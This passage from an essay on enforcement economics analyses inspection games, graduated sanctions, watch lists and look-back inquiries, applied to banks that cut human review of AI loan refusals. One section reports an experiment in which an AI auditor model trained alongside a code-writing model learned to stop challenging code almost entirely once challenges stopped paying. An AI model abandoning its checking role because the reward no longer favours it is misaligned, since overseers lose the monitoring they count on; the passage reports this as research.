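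The penalty affects only the rate of inspection. If the government doubles it to $80 million, the inspector visits 12.5% of the time and the bank still cuts review 20% of the time. The higher penalty deters banks at first, but inspectors then find fewer lapses and turn to other work, and banks notice and start cutting review again. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, credit this result to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who first applied the game to criminal justice.

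In this game, the way to reduce lapses is to change the inspector's payoffs. If better logs halve the cost of an inspection, the rate of lapses falls from 20% to 10%. Another way is to let inspectors keep the fines, as some of Ostrom's village guards did. In the version with this rule that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, a higher fine makes inspecting more attractive and does reduce violations. But an inspector who keeps the fines also has a reason to report lapses that never happened.

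Another weakness of paying for findings is that an inspector who deters nearly every lapse may report as few as one who hardly looks. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitor detects. When several levels of monitoring effort would produce the same count, the authority can get the monitor to choose only the lowest. Raising the expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can obtain.

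### An AI auditor that stopped checking

Agarwal and colleagues saw inspection nearly stop while training two AI models together. One wrote code, and the other could either propose a test to expose a bug or decline to challenge the code. As the first model improved, the second had fewer bugs to find and risked losing points for a bad challenge. Under one fixed set of rewards, it declined 99.7% of the time when checked partway through training, and most of the remaining bugs went unchallenged. Adjusting the rewards during training reduced wrong answers by as much as 52% compared with the alternatives.

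The experiment used small models and rewarded them with points, so it doesn't show how a government inspector would behave. But the auditor stopped checking because it no longer gained points by doing so, which shows that the collapse doesn't require corruption or laziness.

The result about penalties is less robust than the one about inspectors losing interest. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulate limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. Penalties suppressed crime when they were very high or only slightly above the gain from crime, and worked worst in between.

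When simulated inspectors were extremely scarce, though, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. If crime was rare at the start, inspecting wasn't worthwhile, so the inspectors gave up and eventually everyone became a criminal. This is worrying for AI oversight, which has few qualified auditors and firms that mostly comply at first. But the simulated inspectors could only copy one another, so none could start again once all of them stopped, whereas a legislature can order a real agency to resume inspections.

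### Promising to inspect

An agency can be ordered never to stop inspecting. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who commits in advance to a random schedule of inspections. The schedule can be the same one the inspector would have followed without committing, but the firm now obeys the law for as long as the inspector has inspections left.

Suppose there are 100 banks like the one in the table. Without a commitment, the inspector visits 25 of them a year, 20 cut review, and the inspector catches about five of those. If the inspector commits to visiting slightly more than 25, chosen at random, no bank can expect to profit from cutting review, so all 100 keep it. The commitment also makes a higher penalty useful, because doubling the penalty halves the number of visits the inspector has to promise.

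A promise to inspect is hard to keep. The 25 visits cost $10 million a year and, if they work, find no violations, so a finance minister looking for savings could easily conclude that they are a waste. Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx (2015), in *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory*, point out that an agency may have an incentive to announce high inspection probabilities. Announcing inspections is cheaper than carrying them out. A law could therefore set a minimum number of random inspections, fund them with a levy on all banks, and require the agency to publish how many it completed.

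A regulator can tell firms how likely an audit is without revealing the dates. *Governing AI Forgetting (2026)* models audits of whether AI companies really remove people's data from trained models. It assumes that neither side can see what the other has chosen, because audits are commonly unannounced and undisclosed.

The schedule should also leave every bank at risk of another inspection. In von Stengel's model, the firm can count the inspector's visits and knows when none remain. If the law promises each bank at most one visit a year and the inspector comes in March, the bank can cut review for the rest of the year without being caught. A new random draw every month avoids this, provided it includes banks visited the month before. A monthly chance of about 2.4% gives each bank a 25% chance of at least one visit over a year. At that rate, a bank that cut review for a single month would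 gain about $0.83 million and expect to lose about $0.95 million.

### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

People in experiments don't behave quite as the inspection game predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people in Leipzig play a version of the game for real money. Some could steal from another player, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Others could spend 5 points to inspect a possible thief and earned 10 if they caught one. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

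The higher penalty reduced both theft and inspection, and it seems to have affected theft more. In theory, it should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspectors facing the high penalty inspected more often than the theory predicted, which made stealing a worse bet than predicted. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not the perfect strategists the theory assumes.

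This result supports the use of penalties, but less strongly for banks. The players had 15 rounds at each penalty, whereas a bank can watch the regulator for years and has lawyers who can estimate how often it visits. Inspection budgets also adjust slowly, so a 15-round experiment could have missed a decline in inspections that takes an agency ten years.

Firms may not notice when enforcement becomes stricter. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an online experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take money intended for the German Red Cross. That person knew the penalty but not the probability of detection, which another member set between 25% and 85%.

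When someone had deliberately chosen the penalty, enforcers set higher detection probabilities for higher penalties, the opposite of what the inspection game predicts. The potential takers didn't expect this and, on average, guessed about the same detection probability whether the penalty was low or high. A regulator that doubles both its fines and its inspections may therefore get little benefit from the extra inspections until firms hear about them.

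### When the inspector is wrong

Inspectors also find lapses at firms that complied. Suppose this happens to 5% of compliant banks each year. A bank that cuts review expects to end up with 10 − 0.32F, in millions of dollars, and a bank that keeps review expects −0.05F. Keeping review is at least as good when

(0.32 − 0.05) × F ≥ 10

The penalty now has to be about $37 million instead of $31.25 million, because the bank has less reason to comply if it might be punished anyway. A compliant bank also expects to lose about $1.85 million a year (5% of $37 million) to undeserved penalties.

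False findings do much more damage when detection is weak, as the table shows for the same gain of $10 million.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed with no false findings | Penalty needed with 5% false findings | Expected yearly loss of a compliant bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **64%** | $15.6 million | $16.9 million | $0.85 million |
| **32%** | $31.25 million | $37 million | $1.85 million |
| **10%** | $100 million | $200 million | $10 million |
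| **5%** | $200 million | No penalty is enough | Not applicable |

If an audit has a 5% chance of wrongly penalizing an honest bank and a 10% chance of catching a dishonest one, then under a penalty just large enough to deter a lapse, an honest bank expects to lose as much from false findings as a dishonest one gains from its lapse. If the chance of catching a dishonest bank is also 5%, inspectors punish honest and dishonest banks equally often, so no penalty, however large, gives a bank a reason to comply. Over three yearly audits, an honest bank has a 14% chance of at least one false finding.

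A second opinion can help a great deal. Suppose another auditor independently reviews every finding and confirms 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones. The detection probability falls slightly, from 32% to 28.8%, but the rate of false findings falls from 5% to 0.5%. A given penalty therefore deters better, even though the second auditor lets some guilty banks go. The penalty needed drops to about $35 million, and a compliant bank's expected loss drops from $1.85 million to less than $0.2 million.

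Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study how to combine detection and penalties when honest people may be accused. In their example, a lender checks whether loan applicants have faked their income. Applicants respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by what they lose if caught. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations therefore prefers severe penalties and few checks, because fewer checks cost less. Someone who also counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties.

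This preference depends on the assumption that the harm of a false accusation rises faster than the penalty, so that one wrongful $200 million penalty does more harm than ten of $20 million. That seems right for firms, because a large enough penalty can close a business that would have survived a smaller one. In a simple version of the model, the best penalty doesn't depend on how much people gain by cheating, so when cheating becomes more profitable, the right response is to check more often. Once checks are frequent enough to deter cheating, more of them only produce more false accusations.

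### What firms learn when nobody comes

A bank doesn't know the probability of detection and has to estimate it, partly from how often it sees an auditor. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that is unsure whether its inspector is able to carry out audits. More effort makes an audit more likely if the inspector is functioning, but audits are always rare if the inspector is constrained. The firm can see whether an audit took place, and after each period without one, it thinks the inspector is more likely to be constrained.

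Lukyanov's numerical example shows how quickly this could happen. A constrained inspector completes an audit in 2% of periods, and a functioning inspector that tries hard completes one in 80%. At the start, the firm thinks each type is equally likely. An audit detects a violation 90% of the time. A firm that is caught loses what it gained from the violation and also incurs a penalty of four times that gain. A firm that considers only the current period will violate if it thinks the chance of a completed audit is below about 22%.

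If the firm assumes that a functioning inspector always tries hard, its estimates change as follows.

| What the firm has seen | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Chance of an audit next period |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | 50% | 41% |
| **One period without an audit** | 83% | 15% |
| **Two periods without an audit** | 96% | 5% |
| **One audit that found nothing** | 2% | 78% |

A single missed audit is enough to make violation attractive, even if the inspector is functioning and making every possible effort. Lukyanov calls this combination of maximum effort and weak deterrence a capacity trap. Telling the inspector to try harder wouldn't help, because the firm doubts the inspector's ability rather than their willingness.

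One audit restores much of the deterrence, even if it finds nothing. The firm's estimate would fall below 22% again only after three periods without another audit. A clean result also suggests to the inspector that the firm may be honest, which can weaken the case for watching it closely.

The table leaves out the firm's concern for its future. In Lukyanov's model a finding ends the relationship, so a patient firm has more to lose than the table shows. He proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to violation however the players reason about each other, provided the inspector isn't already too confident that the firm is honest. For a fairly patient firm in the same example, the run that guarantees violation is 575 periods. Violation could begin much earlier, so the result doesn't predict when a real firm would start violating.

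Lukyanov also compares inspectorates that audit equally often on average. If the constrained inspector audits 10% of the time instead of 2%, and the functioning one 72% instead of 80%, the firm still starts by estimating a 41% chance of an audit. After one missed audit, however, its estimate falls only to 25%, which is enough to deter it. For a regulator with a fixed budget, this favours protecting a minimum number of audits in bad years over doing as many as possible in good ones. Whether the two approaches cost the same depends on why audits fail, since hiring a few permanent inspectors is easier than getting access to records that a firm refuses to hand over.

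Employers may have learned a similar lesson from New York City's enforcement of its hiring-tool law. An employer that never published an audit could go years without hearing from the city, and each year that passed gave it a little more reason to think nobody was checking.

### The largest penalty a regulator can collect

A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but laws usually cap penalties, and a firm can't pay more than it has. If a lapse saves a firm $10 million and has a 1% chance of being caught, a $1 billion penalty would in theory deter it. But if a lender's owners would lose at most $50 million in a bankruptcy, a $1 billion penalty deters them no more than a $50 million one. Small firms and firms close to failing are therefore hard to deter with financial penalties alone, because they have little to lose.

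A huge penalty is also hard to defend after a mistake. If 5% of inspections of honest banks wrongly find a violation, a regulator that inspected 100 such banks would expect to penalise five of them. The banks might recover from penalties of $37 million each, but at $1 billion each, some would close and others might stop using AI in lending even where it helped applicants. Inspectors who know this may hesitate to report doubtful cases, which would further reduce the low chance of detection that the large penalty was meant to offset.

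Some existing penalties may be large enough to deter firms that are unlikely to be caught. Darapaneni and colleagues consider an Indian company that would spend 100 million rupees a year to comply with data protection law. The maximum penalty is 2.5 billion rupees, and they assume that bad publicity would cost another billion. The company should then comply if the chance of a penalized breach is above about 2.9%. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. Their figures for costs and publicity are illustrative, and a company that uses AI only internally might lose few customers over a lapse. But the conclusion holds whenever the penalty is many times what a company saves by not complying.

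It makes sense, then, to start with the largest penalty a regulator could actually collect and work out the detection probability it requires. If that penalty is $50 million and the gain is $10 million, the probability has to be at least 20%, or 25% with 5% false findings. An auditor who finds 80% of faults in the controls they inspect would reach only 24% by inspecting six of the 20 controls, so they would need to inspect seven.

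If the auditor can't manage that, the regulator can still try to reduce the gain from nominal review. Suppose software picked out the doubtful refusals, so that the bank needed only 30 more officers for meaningful review instead of 100. Nominal review would then save the bank $3 million a year, and a $50 million penalty would deter it at a detection probability of 11%, even with the false findings.

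## Why sanctions start small, and when that fails

A regulator could charge a bank the full $50 million the first time an inspector found its loan officers approving loan refusals without reading them. Standard deterrence theory recommends something like this. As Andreoni notes, Becker and others concluded that governments should set the highest possible penalty for every offence and convict just often enough for the threat to deter people. But in most countries, penalties rise with the severity of the crime. The villages Ostrom studied also departed from the theory by punishing first offences lightly.

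### Sheep, manure and unbranded horses

De Moor and colleagues reproduce three Dutch rules with penalties that rise with repetition.

| Common | Offence | First time | Second time | Third time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coevorden, 1617** | Putting unbranded animals on the common | 1 daalder | 1 more daalder if the animals are still unbranded after eight days | Loss of the animals |
| **Exel, 1621** | Keeping too many sheep | 6 stuivers per extra sheep | Double | An amount to be decided |
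| **Raalterwoold, 1806** | Collecting manure | 2 gulden | 6 gulden | 12 gulden, and 12 each time after that |

Let n be the number of earlier findings against a firm and F(n) the penalty for the next one. The sanction is graduated if F(n) rises with n until it reaches some maximum. For manure in Raalterwoold, F(0) was 2, F(1) was 6, and every later penalty was 12. In Exel the fine also rose with the size of the offence, because offenders paid for each extra sheep.

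The opposite extreme is the "grim trigger", in which everybody responds to a single breach by abandoning the rule for good. According to De Moor and colleagues, game theorists used to think a self-governing commons could work only if its users made this threat, and Ostrom's research helped to correct them. An agreement that rests on this threat is very fragile when findings can be wrong. Suppose 100 banks promise to keep meaningful review until an inspector finds one of them breaking the promise, and each honest bank has a 5% chance of a false finding in a year. Even if every bank kept its promise, the chance of the agreement surviving the first year would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

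### Reasons to be lenient the first time

A small first penalty limits the damage from false findings. Under a flat penalty of $37 million, an honest bank with a 5% yearly chance of a false finding expects to lose $18.5 million over ten years. Suppose the regulator instead issues a warning for the first finding, charges $5 million for the second and $50 million for each later one. The same bank would expect to pay only about $1 million over ten years, because inspectors would rarely make three false findings against it.

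Some real lapses are honest mistakes. A software update might mark 300 refusals as reviewed before any officer has opened them, and the bank might learn of it from the auditor. Once the bank knows, it has good reason to fix the fault, so a large penalty would do little except give it a reason to hide the next one.

Harsh penalties can also provoke retaliation. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) study groups in which punishment now affects how much people can cooperate later. When the people who contributed most punished too readily, their groups were likely to fall into wasteful retaliation. When they punished more patiently, even groups that had started badly did well. A bank can retaliate against its regulator by contesting every finding in court and handing over its records as slowly as the law allows. An inspector who depends on those records has a practical reason to keep the bank cooperative.

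Finally, repetition helps separate wilful firms from unlucky ones. The table shows how likely a bank is to receive findings over ten yearly audits, if each audit is independent and the bank doesn't change its conduct.

| Bank | At least one finding | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps review; 5% of audits are wrong** | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| **Keeps review; 20% of audits are wrong** | 89% | 62% | 32% |
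| **Cuts review; 32% of audits detect it** | 98% | 88% | 67% |

When audit errors are rare, a single finding in ten years is weak evidence against a bank, since 40% of honest banks will have one. Three findings are strong evidence, because a bank that cuts review is almost 60 times as likely to have three as one that doesn't. If a fifth of audits of honest banks are wrong, that ratio falls to about two, and a third of honest banks reach the $50 million penalty. Errors are therefore a reason to start with small penalties, but only while they are too rare to hit the same firm repeatedly. An auditor who misreads the same log every year would make the errors far less independent than the table assumes.

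A model by the biologists Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* (2013), supports the same conclusion. As summarised by Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, graduated punishment works best in the model when false reports are rare and people differ in how strongly they respond to gains and losses. If everybody responded alike, one well-chosen fine could deter them all. When they differ, some people will break the rule whatever the fine, but a fine that grows with the offence still gives them a reason to keep the offence small, provided that reports of what they did are accurate.

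Centralizing punishment doesn't make up for poor information. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports an experiment in which the signal about each person's contribution was correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Giving one authority sole power to punish stopped perverse punishment, but it didn't increase cooperation.

### Evidence from fields and forests

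The broadest test of Ostrom's principles gives graduated sanctions moderate support. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies and coded 77 cases in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. Only 36 of the cases had enough information to compare graduated sanctions with the outcome.

| | Lasting success | Clear failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Graduated sanctions** | 13 | 7 |
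| **No graduated sanctions** | 4 | 12 |

Communities with graduated sanctions succeeded in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for those without. A link this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Success was much more strongly linked to having monitors who answered to the users. In 35 of 38 cases, communities either had such monitors and succeeded or lacked them and failed.

The cases don't show whether leniency helps keep a commons healthy or only works in one that is already healthy. Cox and colleagues describe a similar problem with a study of 95 community forests in India. Forests with guards were in worse condition, and the researchers thought villagers had hired the guards because their forests were already in trouble.

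Communities may also have a scale of penalties on paper without using it. Cox and colleagues describe three communities in Maharashtra, India, that formally had graduated sanctions. Only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest successfully. *Institutional multiplexity*, a study of 21 Namibian communities that share water points, found that every community had graduated sanctions for unpaid contributions in its written rules, but also had conflict over nonpayment.

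De Moor and colleagues are more sceptical. They studied the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, chosen because they had lasted a long time and kept changing their rules. Graduated sanctions made up 7% of the Dutch total, 1% of the Spanish and none of the English. These may be shares of all rules, including the many without a penalty, but even then only about one Dutch sanction in six was graduated. They conclude that graduated sanctions were less important than Ostrom had suggested, and that Dutch commoners reserved them mainly for immediate threats. In Coevorden, the common that used graduated sanctions most, a quarter of them concerned unbranded horses, badly buried animals and neglected fences and ditches.

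This is good evidence that a commons can last for centuries without a written scale of penalties. It is weaker evidence that leniency didn't matter, because archives don't record informal warnings from neighbours, which may often have been the first penalty. The study also didn't include failed commons for comparison. The two sets of results are compatible if graduated sanctions help but a community can manage without them. Cox and colleagues also cite a Zimbabwean district where people preferred to spend their time negotiating over water rather than imposing sanctions. Competing banks don't have those family and church ties, so they probably need formal penalties more.

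The need for graduated sanctions may also depend on the kind of resource. Zosh and colleagues cite a study which found that South Korean fishing communities needed them to manage species that move around, but not species that stay put. If this is because mobile species are harder to monitor, human review would resemble managing those species, since compliance with it is also hard to observe. But the difference could have other causes.

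### Laboratory groups and simulated ones

Experiments avoid some of the doubts about cause and effect. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) had people share a resource in a laboratory. They compared strict sanctions with graduated ones, which depended on the offender's history. They also compared groups that chose their type of sanction with groups that had it imposed on them. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term, but there was only partial evidence that choosing the system helped.

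This is the most direct support for penalties that rise with repetition. The lag makes sense because a scale based on people's records can't distinguish between them until they have records. But the long term in a laboratory is short compared with the years a bank might go without an audit.

Groups left to themselves may not adopt penalties. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, another laboratory study of a shared resource, 54% of groups decided against using penalties, and only about a third developed a system for enforcing their agreements. Groups with such a system had a median score of 397.5 tokens, against 357.7 for those without, and groups that coordinated their punishment did best. Groups with enforcement may have scored higher because they were better organised to begin with, but the result still gives some reason not to leave the choice of penalties to the banks.

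Simulations disagree about whether graduated penalties work better than strict ones. *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) models groups that must gather enough contributions to prevent a possible disaster. When the risk of disaster was low, groups succeeded more than three times as often if both the fines and the cost of enforcement rose with the number of people who failed to contribute. *Strict or graduated punishment?* (Nakamaru, 2015) reports that graduated punishment encouraged cooperation when anyone could meet anyone, and strict punishment did when people dealt only with fixed neighbours. The few leading AI companies look more like fixed neighbours, because they face the same rivals year after year.

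Zosh and colleagues simulated a benevolent planner testing fines on people who were learning from experience how much to take from a shared resource. Graduated fines emerged only when the fine money was lost to the group and people based their decisions on their experience of similar situations. When the planner could return the money to the group, the best policy was a near-maximum fine for any overuse. This second case resembles regulation, where fines usually go to the public. But in these three models the penalty rises with the size of the offence or the harm, not with the number of earlier findings, so they give no direct evidence about how to treat a second lapse.

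### Nineteen unseen lapses

In Exel, the commoners counted everyone's sheep on a fixed day each year, so a farmer with too many could expect a fine soon after the first offence. A bank may first be caught long after its first lapse. Suppose each month of nominal review counts as one lapse and saves the bank $1 million. If each lapse has a probability q of being detected, the bank commits an average of 1 ÷ q lapses by the time one is found. When q is 0.05, that average is 20 lapses, 19 of them undetected, so the bank has gained an average of $20 million by the time it is warned as a first offender.

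Luck makes a large difference to the individual bank. If it commits 20 lapses, there is a 36% chance that inspectors catch none of them and a 5% chance that they catch the first.

After a warning for the first finding, the bank pays $5 million for the second and $50 million for the third. At a detection probability of 0.05, three findings take about 60 lapses on average. Those lapses earn the bank about $60 million, so it comes out about $5 million ahead after paying the $55 million in penalties. At 0.32, three findings take only about nine lapses, which earn about $9 million, so the bank loses about $46 million under the same penalties.

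A bank that plans ahead can do much better than this by returning to meaningful review in time. The table shows its average gain, net of penalties, if it returns after a given finding.

| The bank stops after | Detection probability 0.05 | Detection probability 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| **The warning** | +$20 million | +$3.1 million |
| **The $5 million penalty** | +$35 million | +$1.3 million |
| **The $50 million penalty** | +$5 million | −$46 million |

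If the monthly chance of detection is 0.05, the bank should ignore the warning, because each further month of noncompliance earns it $1 million and the expected penalty is only $0.25 million (0.05 × $5 million). After the second finding, the expected penalty for another month rises to $2.5 million, so the bank should stop, by which point it is about $35 million better off. If the chance is 0.32, the bank should stop after the warning, but it still keeps $3.1 million and pays no penalty.

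The $50 million penalty deters in both cases, but only once a bank has two findings against it. Where detection is very poor, few firms ever reach two findings. If violations in an AI company's internal use of its own systems had a 0.01 probability of being detected each month, the first finding would take 100 months on average, more than eight years. By then the company would probably have replaced the systems, the reviewers and perhaps the managers several times.

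A firm can also delay heavier sanctions. If the regulator counts findings against each subsidiary separately, a bank that lends through ten subsidiaries could collect ten warnings before paying anything, so findings should count against the parent company. They also shouldn't expire quickly. At a detection probability of 0.05, a bank that kept cutting review after its warning would have a 54% chance of getting through the next year without a finding. If the warning lapsed after a year, the bank would then be a first offender again.

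One response to hidden lapses is to punish the visible ones more severely. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) models people who cooperate on the basis of one another's reputations. When failures to cooperate are hard to detect, the most efficient stable norms often include punishment that is costly to carry out, because it helps offset the undetected failures. But if the regulator made the first penalty large enough to cover 19 unseen lapses, a firm with one honest lapse would be punished for 19 it never committed. The regulator therefore needs to find out whether the firm it caught made a single honest mistake or has been hiding other lapses.

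### Closer inspection as the first sanction

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington suggested a way to make a mild first response more effective. He was trying to explain why most American plants seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators inspected them infrequently and seldom fined violators. His explanation was that a regulator can divide firms into two groups according to their records and inspect one group more closely. The first sanction for a violation is a move to that group.

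Suppose each bank on an ordinary list has a 5% chance of inspection each month, and each bank on a watch list has a 10% chance. An inspection always reveals nominal review. A bank caught on the ordinary list pays nothing but moves to the watch list. There, it pays $5 million each time inspectors catch it, and it can leave only after an inspection finds it complying. Cutting review still saves a bank $1 million a month.

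| The bank's strategy | Average gain per month |
|---|---|
| **Always keep review** | $0 |
| **Always cut review** | $0.5 million |
| **Cut review on the ordinary list, keep it on the watch list** | $0.67 million |

A bank that always cuts review gets stuck on the watch list, where it saves $1 million a month and pays an average of $0.5 million in penalties. It does better if it keeps review while on the watch list, because a clean inspection returns it to the ordinary list, where it can save money by reviewing only nominally for another 20 months on average. Each stay on the watch list lasts about ten months, so the bank complies a third of the time and never pays a penalty.

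The regulator makes about two inspections per bank every 30 months. If it spread them evenly, the chance of an inspection would be 6.7% a month and the expected penalty would be $0.33 million, too little to make a bank comply. Concentrating the same number of inspections on banks with a finding produces some compliance.

This result depends on the prospect of getting off the watch list. If a bank needed three clean inspections to leave, it would comply for 30 months to earn 20 months of profit, an average of $0.4 million a month over the whole period. It would earn more by cutting review all the time and paying the penalties. A regulator that wants long probation therefore needs a higher chance of inspection or a larger penalty. At a 25% chance of inspection, for example, the expected penalty on the watch list is $1.25 million a month, so the bank would comply there however long it had to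 stay.

Closer inspection also helps when findings may be wrong. Extra visits should soon clear an honest bank that was put on the watch list by mistake, while a dishonest one has to change or risk a penalty. *Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment* gives another reason to prefer detection to large fines. The same fine can deter some people too much and others too little, and raising the probability of detection can then work better.

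More visits help only if inspectors learn more from them. For human oversight, closer inspection should therefore mean frequent planted test cases, copies of the logs taken without notice, and private interviews with the officers. The regulator also has to keep enough inspectors free to watch every firm on the list. If a single scandal added thirty banks at once, inspections might become no more frequent than before.

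Under Harrington's remedy, the bank in the example still cuts review two-thirds of the time. It can profit until inspectors first catch it, comply while they are watching, and go back to nominal review once they leave. Closer inspection affects only what happens after a finding, so the bank keeps the $20 million it has already gained.

### Looking back

A look-back is an inquiry into earlier, undetected lapses, opened after inspectors find one. It lets the regulator count the lapses themselves instead of the times inspectors caught one. A bank can still receive a warning if the inquiry shows that its lapse was isolated. But if the inquiry finds nominal review in each of the previous 19 months, the bank has 20 lapses to answer for and no good claim to be treated as a first offender.

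Ordinary enforcement often works this way. British tax authorities, for instance, can usually reassess the past four years, or six if the taxpayer was careless and twenty if the taxpayer deliberately paid too little.

Taking back the $20 million would remove the profit but might not deter the bank, because it could stop before anyone caught it. Suppose the bank plans to cut review for a fixed number of months and then return to meaningful review. If inspectors catch it during those months, they find every earlier month of nominal review in the look-back, but they never discover the lapses once it has stopped. The table shows the smallest penalty per month of nominal review that makes this plan unprofitable when the detection probability is 0.05.

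| Planned length | Chance that nobody catches the bank | Penalty needed per month found |
|---|---|---|
| **1 month** | 95% | $20 million |
| **12 months** | 54% | $3.4 million |
| **20 months** | 36% | $2.3 million |
| **60 months** | 5% | $1.2 million |

A look-back doesn't help deter a lapse of a single month, because the required penalty is still the gain divided by the probability of detection. But with a look-back, a penalty only a little larger than the gain is enough to deter a scheme that lasts five years. Look-backs are therefore most useful against long-running, profitable nominal review that would otherwise receive only a warning. To deter short lapses, the regulator still needs a large penalty or better detection.

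The inquiry needs old evidence. If the bank deletes its logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the EU's AI Act, a regulator relying on them can look back only six months. If the bank continues until caught, that period would cover about five of the 20 lapses on average, and the penalty for each would have to be about $3.8 million to cancel the gain. Records of payroll and lending volumes are usually kept longer than logs, and can still show that the bank had too few officers for the number of loans it refused.

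A regulator could also presume that a lapse began just after the last clean inspection, unless the firm shows that it started later. The firm would then have a reason to keep its logs. The presumption would be harsh on a firm that nobody had inspected for years, so the regulator should have to show that similar lapses occurred at more than one point in the period.

Look-backs can also correct false findings. If an auditor blamed an officer's carelessness for a problem caused by a slow computer, the earlier files will probably look sound, and the second set of investigators should notice. But look-backs also make being caught worse for a guilty firm, which gives it more reason to destroy records or fight the first finding. A lower penalty for firms that report their own past lapses before an inspector arrives would counter this, as long as the penalty still exceeded what the firm gained from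 the lapses.

### Parents who paid to be late

A small first fine may increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. A well-known example comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Some parents picked up their children late, so a teacher had to stay with the children. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four introduced no fine.

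Lateness rose at the centres that introduced the fine and settled at about twice its earlier level. It stayed high after those centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt that being late imposed on the teacher, but once there was a fine, they saw extra care as a service they could buy. Or they may have been unsure what the centre would do about lateness, and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. Either could explain why dropping the fine didn't reduce lateness, since parents wouldn't easily forget that lateness had a price or that the centre was lenient.

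The result doesn't apply directly to firms. A bank that already treats review as a cost to minimise feels no guilt that a fine could displace. It also knows that its regulator can impose larger penalties, whereas the parents paid the same small amount each time. And the teacher would notice almost any late parent, while a bank may be caught for only one lapse in twenty. At that rate, a $5 million penalty averages $0.25 million per lapse, a quarter of what the lapse saves, so it is too low to deter the bank whether or not anybody thinks of it as a price.

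Still, some of the people who make a bank's decisions care about more than money. A compliance manager who says "the law forbids this" may win an argument with the head of lending. Once a fine of $5 million is published, the head of lending can reply that nominal review saves more than that in six months. A mild first response can also teach managers what the parents seem to have learned about the day-care centres. This risk is plausible, but we can't infer from ten day-care centres how common it would be among banks.

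Ostrom thought that a small penalty reassured people that others were watching and would catch cheats. In Haifa, a small penalty apparently made breaking the rule seem acceptable. One difference is that the penalties in Coevorden escalated. A farmer who paid the first daalder still had to brand his animals within eight days, and if he kept refusing, he lost them. In Haifa, a parent who was late again paid the same fine.

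For human oversight, this is a reason to leave small fines out of the first step. The regulator could instead issue a warning, order the bank to restore meaningful review by a fixed date, put it on the watch list and open a look-back. None of these gives managers a fixed sum to weigh against the savings. An honest bank could comply fairly cheaply, while a bank that had been saving $1 million a month would have to hire its officers and wait to learn how much of its past conduct the investigators could reconstruct.

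## How penalties can be scaled to the severity of a lapse

A regulator has to judge how serious a lapse was, as well as count the bank's earlier findings. A warning, a deadline and a look-back are a reasonable first response to a bank that may have made an honest mistake, but they are too mild for a bank whose manager forged the loan officers' approvals. Either lapse could be the first one an inspector catches at the bank, so the number of earlier findings can't distinguish them.

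### Five questions about a lapse

A lapse can be serious in one respect and trivial in another, so it helps to ask about each separately.

| Question | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| **What failed?** | The record of a review is missing | Officers rushed, nobody reviewed, or somebody falsified the record |
| **How grave were the decisions, and can anyone reverse them?** | The bank refused an overdraft that it can still grant | A hospital gave a patient the wrong dose |
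| **How many were there, and for how long?** | 96 refusals in two days | Every refusal for a year |
| **Did the firm know?** | A software fault went unnoticed | Managers ordered it |
| **Did the firm report it?** | Within days, before anyone asked | It denied the lapse until an inspector produced evidence |

The EU's AI Act has authorities consider much the same factors when they set a fine. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, whether the firm acted intentionally or negligently, what it gained, and whether it notified the authority. The Act doesn't weight these factors.

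It seems better for a regulator to let each factor determine a different part of the response than to score the factors and add up the points. A total can mislead, because one unreviewed dose that killed a patient might score the same as ten thousand rushed overdraft decisions. How serious the harm is and whether it can be reversed determine how quickly the regulator must act. The number of decisions and the length of the lapse affect the size of the fine and how many files the firm has to reopen. A repair plan alone is too mild for a firm that knew about the lapse, and a firm that reported itself should pay less.

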